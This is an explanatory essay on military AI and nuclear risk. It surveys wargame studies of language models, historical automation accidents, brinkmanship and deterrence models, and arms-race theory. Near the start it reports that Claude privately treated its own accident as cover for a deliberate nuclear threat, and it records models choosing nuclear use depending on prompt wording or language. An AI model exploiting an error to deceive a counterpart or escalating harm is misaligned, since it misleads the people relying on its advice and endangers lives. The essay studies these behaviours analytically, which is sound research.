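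Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but that number mostly reflects the accident rates Payne chose. With about 13 nuclear-level moves per game, those rates would produce at least one accident in 49% to 88% of games. The models' responses to accidents are more informative. In its private reasoning, Claude treated one of its own accidents as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, since the opponent did not know it had been an accident. A state can therefore have reason not to admit an accident, which makes it reasonable for its rival to doubt even true explanations.

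### The same model in different tests

A larger study found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time.

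The choice of models does not fully explain the difference, because this study included GPT-5.2, as did Payne's and Touchent's.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Separate multiple-choice questions | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A game with a fixed last turn | Every game |
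| Touchent | One final move, in which a nuclear launch guarantees victory and the enemy cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 decisions on average. The highest rate of nuclear use in the benchmark was 1.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If two players used nuclear weapons at that rate, and each decision were independent, about 45% of 31-decision games would include nuclear use. That is much closer to Payne's 95%, but still less than half of it.

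The rules of Payne's game probably explain some of the rest. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a player that held back while its opponent climbed automatically lost ground. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in the games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight games. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

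League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation depends more on a game's objectives than on the model's disposition. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed nations through a border crisis. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and they do not know which difference mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a rival explanation, that the text these models learn from contains far more about coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson propose running a single model a few hundred times to distinguish between the explanations.

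If objectives do cause the escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because armed forces rarely ask for advice without an objective. Rivera and colleagues expected real military users to give their models goals too.

Small changes in wording or settings can also make a model more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Nearly eliminating the randomness in the model's choice of words cut its average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to consider de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and reduced the number of nuclear actions from about six in ten games to zero. The nations still became more hostile over the 14 days, but more slowly. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the more restrained nations achieved their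 goals, and a military may not want a model that avoids escalation by giving way, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's open-ended games.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, found that prompt wording could make models escalate more or less. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back down almost to its usual level. The dispute is mainly between allies, so the results are weaker evidence of how models would handle a clash between rival militaries.

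The language of a prompt can affect whether a model launches nuclear weapons. In one of Touchent's scenarios, where the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so switching to Japanese is not a general safeguard. In another of Touchent's scenarios, where Claude's side was already winning, telling it in English to do all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%.

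Asking the same question again can change the answer too. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Operators cannot easily predict such a model, even if it rarely recommends nuclear use. Some of this inconsistency comes from the randomness setting, which users can change and Jensen's team left fairly high. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

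Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may behave differently. Lamparth's group had already noticed in 2024 that results were sensitive to test design, and that sensitivity has persisted as the models have changed.

### Models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken

Nuclear crises combine several games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on these games separately, using 1,535 short scenarios. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. Across all the scenarios, models failed to choose the action that was best for the two sides together 39% of the time.

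| Game | Average share of choices that were best for both sides together | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Stag Hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |

A self-interested player should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a low score there is not a reasoning mistake. A state that followed the advice of the model that scored 98% could end up with the sucker's payoff, S. The Stag Hunt result is more worrying, because the models cooperated only a little more than half the time even without a temptation to cheat. The Chicken scores make the models look better than they are, because the scoring often counted one side backing down as equal to mutual restraint.

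Cobben and colleagues also changed the games to encourage cooperation, and adding a mediator worked best. As in the other model tests, the whole conflict consists of text, which is a weakness. Another AI model, GPT-5.1, wrote this study's scenarios and checked their quality.

### From chatbots to weapons

How a chatbot behaves when it plays a president in a wargame is weak evidence of how a drone or a missile battery will behave. The chatbot reads a description of a crisis and writes a decision. The vision software in a drone labels objects in camera images as, for example, "truck" or "launcher", and has no representation of the crisis. Its most dangerous failure is a wrong label, and how often that happens depends on the drone's sensors, the software's training images and the enemy's attempts to fool it. A wargame about nuclear strategy doesn't measure any of these.

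Chatbots are also imperfect stand-ins for leaders. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an imagined Arctic crisis in November 2025. It applied realistic pressure through economic coercion and deniable operations, but the institute found it weak at modelling leaders' psychology and the institutional friction that can slow a real government down. Some model decisions may not respond to the situation at all. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, the AI player for France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

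The tests are more relevant to command staffs. Keating writes that the general in charge of US forces in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT for help with command decisions, and that American forces widely used Claude and Maven in the bombing of Iran. For uses like these, it matters whether a model's advice changes what people decide. None of the model experiments described here had a person receive the advice and make the final choice, and Jensen and colleagues list this as future work.

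### What real accidents add

Accidents with fielded systems are better evidence about weapons, even though the best-known cases involve older automation whose rules people wrote by hand.

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track and classify aircraft and missiles and, in some modes, fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait when the system classified it as an anti-radar missile. The signal that should have identified it as friendly was not working. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. A British military inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operators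 had learned to trust the software. It added that with so many flights over so many batteries, even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone eventually.

These deaths show that the first two links in the chain, a serious machine error and a lethal act before anyone corrects it, can happen in a real war. The usual remedy is human approval, but in the Tornado case people did approve the shot. Approval makes the second link less likely only if the person has enough time and some independent reason to doubt the machine.

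Stanislav Petrov had both on 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov had more time than the Patriot crew, minutes rather than a single minute, and he was not the apparent target of a missile. Nobody can say how close this came to war, since more senior officials would still have had to order a launch if he had passed the warning on.

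The evidence for the third link, in which the other side takes an error for a deliberate act, is thinner. Between the two Patriot shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange went no further because the pilot and the Patriot crew belonged to the same armed forces and could soon find out what had happened. Britain raided Berlin in 1940 in response to a German accident, but no machine caused that accident. Where AI is involved, misreading by a rival has mostly appeared in simulations whose designers made it likely. In Payne's game, for example, the rules hid the cause of every accident from the opponent.

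The fourth link, in which the rival's response leads to war, remains an inference. No known war has begun because of an error by an AI system, and governments can believe the worst about an incident without fighting over it. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Beijing did not accept the American explanation, and a diplomatic crisis followed, but not a war. Keating cautions that relations between the two countries were friendlier then and that China's military was much smaller, so a similar mistake today might start a war. The two governments also had weeks to argue about what had happened, with no automated forces facing each other in the meantime.

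## When unpredictability is an advantage

The case for making military AI predictable assumes that both rivals want to reduce the risk of accidental war. But a state in a dispute may want its rival to fear such a war, because a frightened rival is more likely to back down. An agreement that removed the risk would also remove this pressure on the rival.

### Pressing a rival with a shared risk

Schelling called this kind of pressure the "threat that leaves something to chance". Brinkmanship is a contest in which each side applies it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, which makes both more likely to fall, and the other may give in to make him stop.

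Suppose state B holds an island that is worth 10 to B and 20 to state A. Each would lose 1,000 in a war, so neither would choose to fight one over the island, and B would not believe a threat from A to start one. A instead sends poorly tested autonomous boats to crowd B's patrols until B leaves. This creates a 1.5% chance of a war that nobody orders. B now loses 15 on average by staying, more than the island is worth to it, so it leaves. A would have accepted a risk of up to 2% to get the island.

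If both sides had first agreed to make their boats dependable, the chance of war might be only 0.1%. B's expected loss from staying would be 1, so B would stay and A would get nothing. A therefore has a reason to refuse the agreement, and B has a reason to propose it.

In this example, predictability helps the side that cares less about the dispute, which may often be the United States. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, warned in a May 2026 speech, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, that an opponent fighting close to home may see more at stake than Americans do. If so, Washington has more reason than Beijing to make a clash near China's coast more predictable.

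Brinkmanship is riskier when A doesn't know how much B cares. If the island is worth 30 to B, B will stay. If the boats create a 1.5% risk of war every week, the total risk reaches 14% after ten weeks, an expected loss of 140 for each side. Yet the expected loss from one more week is only 15, so each may hold on, hoping the other is about to quit.

A leader must also be able to lower the risk once the rival gives way. Faulty software endangers both sides even when A wants nothing from B, and neither government knows by how much. A could make its boats dependable and pressure B in other ways, such as sending crewed warships dangerously close.

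But a leader cannot have complete control of the risk either. If B can see that A is able to end the danger at any moment, B can wait for A to lose its nerve. A may therefore want machines that are dependable most of the time but that it can give more freedom in a crisis, as RAND's wargame players did to signal resolve. Brinkmanship thus gives a state a reason to reject strict limits on what its machines may do in a crisis, though little reason to tolerate everyday faults.

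### Giving the decision to a machine

A state can also use a machine to remove its own ability to back down. In the story that gives Chicken its name, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still prevent a crash. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, once A has committed to standing firm, B gets 2 by giving way and 1 by standing firm, so B gives way and A gets 4. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, each gets 1.

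The other driver has to know about the commitment. Suppose B thinks A will give way unless A has committed itself. B should then stand firm if it puts the chance of a commitment below one half. A secret commitment doesn't change B's estimate, so B may still stand firm, and A can no longer avoid the crash. A would have done better to keep the steering wheel, swerve and receive 2.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that once Soviet officials activated it, its sensors checked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system tested its communications link to the leadership. If the link had failed, launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a person still made the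 final decision. Some form of the system may still be active.

Perimeter may have let Soviet leaders wait for better evidence of an attack, like the airborne bombers in Schelling's example, because Soviet forces could retaliate even after the leaders were dead. That benefit does not depend on the enemy knowing about the system. Moscow did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War, which made it a poor way to frighten Washington.

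Announcing an automated system may not be enough either, because the rival must believe that it is switched on and that nobody will override it. A software setting is harder to see than a steering wheel lying in the road. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate the system or stake its reputation on a public statement. They also argue that a threat could become more credible even if the rival is only partly convinced.

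They tested this idea with a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his troops there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version he makes the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically. In September 2023 they gave 800 members of the British public one version each. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did, and 20% of them strongly opposed such an attack, compared with 10.9% of the others. But support for attacking was still between 42% and 47%.

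Schwartz and Horowitz then ran two more studies, one with about 1,060 members of the public and one with 117 members of Parliament. They dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. Each of the three studies gave some support to the idea that automation strengthens a threat, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". All the respondents in the first study read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, and the automated version said they had also confirmed that the system was on. A real government might not have that confirmation.

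In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the public expected more accidents from the automated system, but the members of Parliament did not. Fear of an accident could make a target give way, but it could also weaken the threat, because a target has little reason to obey if obeying doesn't make it much safer. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of firing if NATO crosses the line and a 5% chance of firing by mistake if NATO does not. Obeying then cuts the risk by 85 percentage points. If the chance of a mistake is 60%, obeying cuts the risk by only 30 points.

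An automated commitment therefore works best when the machine is dependable and the rival knows exactly what will trigger it. This gives a state a reason to reject an agreement that keeps humans in control of nuclear weapons, but no reason to want an unpredictable machine.

### Cheap weapons and costly signals

Autonomous weapons also affect whether a rival believes an ordinary threat of war. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) starts from a standard condition in bargaining theory. A state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is above zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it would win and *c* is its cost of war.

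Suppose a strong state has an 80% chance of winning something worth 10, and war would cost it 12. Fighting is worth −4 on average, so any threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 3, fighting is worth 5 and the threat is genuine. The state would even fight over something worth 4. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong states with these weapons to threaten weak ones more often over minor issues. Remotely piloted drones already let states use force with less risk to their own people. The United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015.

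Rivals of similar strength can badly damage each other's homelands, so their losses in a war would be heavy whatever weapons they send to the front. If those losses would total 1,000, saving 9 on crews and equipment hardly matters. Sending cheap boats is also weak evidence of a state's resolve, because a bluffing state could send them too. Sterbenz and Trager expect such rivals to keep using signals that risk more, such as tripwire forces. These are small groups of soldiers who could not stop an attack, but whose deaths would make it hard for their government to stay out of the war.

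This suggests that the United States and China would lose little bargaining power by limiting autonomous weapons. The exception is brinkmanship, where even a cheap autonomous boat can pressure a rival if the boat might start a war by accident.

### When the danger of an accident deters

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models how the danger of accidental nuclear war affects deterrence. A defender first chooses how strong to make its conventional forces, which determines *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something from the defender. If the challenger tries, the defender can fight or give way.

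A war ends in either a conventional victory for one side or an unintended nuclear exchange. The exchange happens at a rate *n*, which is higher when forces are more accident-prone or launch decisions are more automated. Conventional victory happens at a rate of α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where α is a constant and *p* is the defender's chance of winning. Evenly matched sides therefore fight for longer, which gives accidents more time to happen. If α is 1 and *n* is 0.5% a month, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is about 0.12% when the sides are equal and 0.045% when the defender has a 90% chance of winning.

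To deter an attack, the defender must be strong enough to be willing to fight, and the challenger must expect to lose more than it gains by fighting. A higher risk of accidents helps deterrence by making war worse for the challenger, but it also makes war worse for the defender, which may then need better odds of winning before it will fight.

The numbers in this example are invented. Both sides value the prize at *v*. Each side loses 10 a month from fighting and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear exchange. With no accident risk, the monthly burden of war, *b*, is 10. An accident risk of 0.5% a month adds 5, raising *b* to 15. With α at 1, the challenger stays away if *p* is at least *v*/*b*, and the defender is willing to fight if *p* is at least 1 − *v*/*b*. The defender needs *p* to meet the higher of these two thresholds.

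| Value of the prize to each side | Chance of winning the defender needs, with no accident risk | Chance of winning the defender needs, with a 0.5% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 73% |

When the prize is worth 9, the danger of an accident lets the defender deter an attack with weaker forces. Schram suggests that nuclear risk gave the West this advantage in West Germany, which both sides valued highly. The defender saves money, and since no attack comes, neither side runs the risk of a wartime accident. In this case, that is a serious argument against making forces more predictable.

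When the prize is worth 4, the danger has the opposite effect. The challenger knows that the defender is reluctant to fight, so the defender must arm more heavily or give way. Schram notes that the effect is harder to predict when one side cares much more than the other. According to Colby, the United States could face many such conflicts.

In Schram's model, greater nuclear danger always makes war less common, but partly because defenders give way more often. A defender that does fight may use much more force to end the war quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution so decisively in 1956, despite the risk of a confrontation with the West.

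Some of the model's assumptions fit military AI badly. It treats short wars as safer, but two drone swarms could start escalating within seconds. Schram says future work should consider cases where fast decisions or a heavier first strike increase the risk. The model also leaves out dangers that arise before any fighting, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis or a false alarm in peacetime. Only the defender can build up its forces in the model, and Schram acknowledges that some of the results could change if the challenger could too.

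### A rival can beat what it understands

A more practical objection is that a rival can use what it learns about a system to defeat that system. CSIS expects states to attack selected parts of each other's military networks, which would make knowing where a rival uses AI more valuable. The US government is also becoming more guarded. The Department of War's *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026) argues that the detailed public defence reviews of the 1990s were possible only because the United States had no rival of comparable power.

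However, a state can hide its tactics and still make its systems dependable. Suppose an autonomous boat can pass a blockade on the left or the right, and the enemy can guard only one side. If the enemy knows the boat always goes left, it will catch the boat every time. If the boat chooses a side at random, the enemy will catch it only half the time, even if the enemy knows how it chooses. The boat can still reliably obey all its orders, including an order never to fire first.

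This fully answers the objection to making a system predictable to its operators, but only partly answers the objection to making it predictable to a rival. An enemy that knows the boat will never fire first can safely come close enough to jam it. A navy could disclose only some of the boat's limits, but the enemy would then have less reason to feel safe and might ask to inspect the boat, which could expose other weaknesses.

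Keeping a rival ignorant also has dangers. CSIS warns that a state might blind part of an enemy's network and accidentally set off an automatic retaliation system. In its wargame, the players who lacked information about Purple's AI wanted both sides to understand each other's capabilities better. A state with a system like Perimeter would have good reason to tell its rival which parts of its network to leave alone.

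### Safer wars may be more common

Two states may be more willing to fight a small war if they are confident that it will not become nuclear. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Predictable AI could have this effect by making limited wars less likely to escalate.

Suppose a challenger expects to gain 8 from a limited war and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the limited war has a 1% chance of becoming nuclear, attacking has an expected value of −2, so the challenger holds back. If more predictable AI cuts that chance to 0.5%, the expected value rises to 3, so it attacks. The chance of nuclear war from this dispute has then risen from zero to 0.5%. If the challenger would have attacked anyway, the same improvement halves the chance of nuclear war. Across many disputes, more predictable AI reduces the total risk only if it cuts the risk per war by a larger factor than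 it increases the number of wars.

Nuclear-armed states sometimes fight limited wars, as India and Pakistan have. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir near Kargil, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept their presence. India fought back, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that sceptics of nuclear threats treat the war as a failed attempt at blackmail. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the two countries' brief conflict in May 2025 quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. But these cases don't show whether either government fought because it thought nuclear escalation had become less likely.

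### Trying to win at escalation control

States may want to control escalation to win a war as well as to survive it. At a US Strategic Command conference on 5 August 2026, Colby discussed a review of when and how the United States might use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) quotes him as wanting limited options that "advantage us and stand the chance of favorably managing escalation" without an "inexorable spiral". In *If You Want Peace, Prepare for Nuclear War* (2018), he had called for the strategy and weapons to "fight a limited nuclear war and come out on top".

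These remarks concern nuclear weapons rather than AI, but they show how cooperation on escalation can be limited. Two governments may both want a war to stop before it becomes catastrophic, while each wants the other to give way.

Some American supporters of a larger nuclear force think the United States can control escalation without a rival's help. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes their view that superiority at the higher levels of nuclear war would deter an enemy from responding effectively to American action at the lower levels. Colby seems to doubt that this is possible against China. He said neither country can "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons.

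If neither side can dominate, a limited strike will stay limited only if the other side recognises it as limited. In Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), Colby warns that one side could misread a military move as preparation for an all-out attack and respond on a far greater scale. He describes the resulting pressure as "almost by definition not in our interests". Even a Pentagon that plans to win a limited war therefore benefits if Chinese warning systems can distinguish a small attack from a large one.

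China would benefit from reliable warning systems too. But if Washington knew how reliable they were, it might think a limited strike was safer to launch. Beijing therefore has a reason to make its systems reliable and to leave Washington unsure that they are.

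## Racing to deploy, and whether to share safety methods with a rival

A state may field undependable AI even if it gains nothing from frightening its rival, because it fears being second. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) says that three memoranda issued by the US Department of War on 9 January 2026 set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth telling commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. The department's strategy memo (2026) requires its leading AI projects to show progress every month, with a first demonstration by their intended users within six months. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports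 that Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers he was "blowing up".

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models why a government might cut corners on safety even if a disaster would hurt it as much as its rival. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a capability, *x*, which reflects things like its wealth, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is *x* − *s*, so choosing more safety slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both.

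Winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the winner's technology works, the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) measures the enmity between the two states. When η is 0.9, the loser gets 0.1, which is hardly better than a disaster.

The better performer can still lose. If a state leads by *g* in performance, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*mg*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 5 and 98% when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

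The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It carried out the first test in 1945 although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Germany was not close to having a bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to promote the American bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

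### What each side knows about the other

Better information might have calmed that race, but it can make other races worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three settings, in which each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both.

Suppose the better performer always wins the race. Enmity is 0.9, A's capability is 1.0 and B's is 0.9, and both know this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. B's payoff is then almost 0.4, compared with 0.05 if it lets A win. To stop B from overtaking, A has to cut its safety to 0.11, where B's payoff is about 0.01 whether it overtakes or not. A then wins with an 89% chance of disaster.

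If B's capability is only 0.2, B would have to give up nearly all safety to overtake A, so A can choose a safety level of 0.89 and still win. If A does not know B's capability, it chooses 0.53 in both cases.

| B's capability, when A's is 1.0 | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 11% |

Revealing capabilities therefore nearly doubles the risk when the two rivals are close, and cuts it by about three quarters when they are far apart. If both cases were equally likely, disclosure would raise the average risk slightly, from 47% to 50%. In a less decisive race, disclosure lowers the average risk because close rivals gain less by cutting corners. In simulations with enmity at 0.9, disclosure switches between raising and lowering the average risk when *m* is about 6, where a lead of 0.2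 wins about 77% of the time.

States that don't know even their own capability are never more dangerous than states that do, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, the chance of disaster in the most decisive race is 20% when neither state knows its own capability and 49% when each knows only its own. But governments usually know something about their own programmes.

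Cold War history suggests that information about a rival's progress could either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had only four. Knowing the truth earlier might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, news of its small lead made Washington speed up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. These cases show that information changed how fast states moved, but they provide little evidence of how much safety the states gave up.

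All this concerns how capable a rival is, not how its systems will behave. A navy can tell a rival that its patrol boats always keep 500 metres away without revealing how good their software is. The danger of disclosure in a close race is therefore a reason to be careful about publishing test scores, but not necessarily rules of conduct.

Another limitation of the basic model is that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas two militaries can both field unsafe AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's safety matters too. When the two sides' safety counts equally, the 20% risk in the example above rises to 56%. As in the accident model, each state takes too little care because its rival gets part of the benefit.

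### When a laggard gambles

A state that is behind can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that gradually learn more over many periods. In each period, a state can hold back, field the most powerful version it can build, or field a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is the worst outcome for both states.

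They find that a laggard gambles on an unsafe system if losing would be very bad for it and the system has a reasonable chance of winning. A simplified example shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose a state can avoid losing a race only by immediately fielding an untested system, which has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that lowers the state's payoff by 100. If the system neither wins nor causes a disaster, the state still loses the race.

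| Cost of losing | Chance that the untested system wins | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 60 | 46 |
| 20 | 30% | 20 | 22 |
| 60 | 5% | 60 | 61 |

The state gambles only in the first case. In the second, it does not mind losing enough to gamble, and in the third, its chance of winning is too small.

Helping a desperate laggard catch up can make both sides safer, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a system it understands. But helping a state that had given up may bring it close enough to the leader to gamble. The leader may also take more risks, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues warn outside powers against concluding that they should widen or narrow the gap between two rivals. Reducing enmity between the rivals may work better, and in their model it never increases the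 risk.

### When safer systems get more use

Making the technology safer could help both sides, but people may use a technology more, or more boldly, once it is safer. This is called risk compensation.

Suppose a rival's autonomous boats create a 0.5% chance of an accidental war each year, and such a war would do each side 1,000 units of harm. A new safety method halves the risk per patrol. The benefit to the other side depends on how many more patrols the rival then sends.

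| Rival's patrols after the improvement | Yearly chance of war from its boats | Gain to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Up by half | 0.375% | 1.25 |
| Doubled | 0.5% | 0 |
| Tripled | 0.75% | −2.5 |

Halving the risk per patrol achieves nothing if the number of patrols doubles.

The effect can be larger if safety research leads a state to field a more dangerous kind of system. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, one of two mildly hostile states starts ahead. When the most powerful version of the technology has a 22% chance of causing a disaster per use, neither state fields it. They field the weaker version if the trailing state catches up, and the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If researchers cut the risk of the powerful version to 16% per use, both states field it immediately, and the chance of disaster over the race rises to about 17%.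 Even if researchers cut the risk to 5% per use, the overall chance is about 5%, which is higher than the original 4%.

Risk compensation is less of a worry between bitter enemies. They may already be fielding the most powerful systems they have, in which case making those systems safer simply reduces the risk. A safety method may therefore do more good when used by a very hostile rival than by a mildly hostile one. Hegseth's memo suggests that the United States is already willing to field imperfect AI. If so, better safety methods might not speed up deployment much, but they could still lead commanders to trust the systems with more tasks.

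Stafford and colleagues worried in 2022 that partial progress on safety would lead governments to field fully autonomous weapons they had so far held back. Russia's autonomous drones show that this restraint is already weakening. Nobody has measured how much of the change is due to better safety rather than jamming and the pressure of war.

### Locks for an enemy's weapons

During the Cold War, the United States had to decide whether to make an enemy's weapons safer. President Eisenhower had authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war, but he wanted his forces to be able to act if they lost contact with Washington.

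His successor, John F. Kennedy, worried about the weapons the United States was sending to its NATO allies. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or a mentally disturbed person might try to fire one. Their solution was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until its operator enters a secret code.

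Washington also had reason to want such locks on Soviet weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. CSET says only that the United States offered to share the locks. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons themselves. A more complicated lock, built deep into a warhead, would be harder to share because explaining it could reveal how the warhead works.

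The locks also gave Moscow little military advantage. They could help it control its weapons, but not make them more powerful or more accurate.

Even these locks may have led to some risk compensation. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to install the locks. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also removed a reason not to station more abroad.

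### Safer AI can be more effective AI

Many AI safety methods are hard to separate from military performance. CSET warns that cooperation on safety could help rivals field military AI "more quickly and effectively". A drone whose vision software makes fewer mistakes will hit fewer buses and more missile launchers. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which makes the models both safer and more capable.

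In the patrol boat example, a state gains 2.5 by sharing a method that halves the rival's risk, as long as the rival doesn't send more patrols. If the method also makes the rival's boats better at fighting, and the sharing state loses 2 on average as a result, it still gains 0.5 overall. But if the rival also sends 50% more patrols, the sharing state loses 0.75 overall.

The objection is weaker for methods that only restrain a system. A reliable way to recall a drone swarm, or to keep a boat at least 500 metres from a foreign ship, is more like a lock on a warhead. It doesn't help the swarm find targets. But a commander who trusts the recall signal might launch the swarm more readily, so risk compensation remains a problem.

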